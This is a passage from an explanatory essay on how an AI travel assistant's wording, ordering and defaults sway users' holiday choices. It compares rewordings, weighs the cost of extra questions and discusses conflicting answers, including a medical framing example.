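|---|---|---|
| Drop the word "relaxing" | "Would you like a week at a beach resort, a city break or a walking holiday? I'll look at beach resorts if you have no preference." | The beach is first on the list and is the default |
| Shuffle the list and change the default | "Would you like a walking holiday, a week at a beach resort or a city break? If you're not sure, I'll show you one of each." | The list leaves out camping and staying at home |
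| Ask an open question first | "What would make this a good week for you?" The list follows, with "something else" and "not sure yet" added. | The listed options still look like the normal ones |
| Show what the answer changed | "You said you mainly want to sleep, and you picked the beach. Shall I search only for beach resorts, or include inland cottages?" | The assistant chose which alternative to mention |

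The last version is much better than the original, but no rewording would remove all of its influence on the user's answer. The planner still asks about the kind of holiday before the budget or who else is coming, and a user who has just pictured a beach may set a different budget. "A good week" suggests pleasure, which may not suit someone who feels they ought to visit a parent. Mentioning the cottage could also change the mind of a user who was happy with the beach, though leaving it out would have been a choice too.

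### What the remedies cost

The original question took one message and the rewritten version takes three, so asking about ten details of a trip would take 30 messages instead of ten. Longer exchanges may also undo some of the benefit if tired users are more easily swayed by wording, as Pilli and Nallur's results weakly suggest.

An assistant therefore has to choose which answers to check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the right kind of holiday is worth 10 to the user and the wrong kind 4, and that 15% of users would have been better served by the answer they'd give to another wording. Checking the answer is then worth at most 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 to the average user. If the wrong plane seat is worth only 0.5 less to the user than the right one, checking that answer is worth at most 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. If the bother of each question takes away 0.3, the assistant should check the kind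 of holiday but not the seat.

Checking also produces conflicting answers, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them. The latest answer may come from a user who wants the questions to end. The best-informed answer depends on who supplied the information. The assistant could point out the conflict and let the user resolve it, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews showed that not everyone will. The assistant can keep both options open only until the user has to book.

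If a user would enjoy either holiday, conflicting answers hardly matter. They matter far more when a patient chooses surgery after reading survival figures but radiotherapy after reading the same results stated as deaths. A doctor who asks both ways learns that the choice depends on the description, but still has to schedule one treatment.
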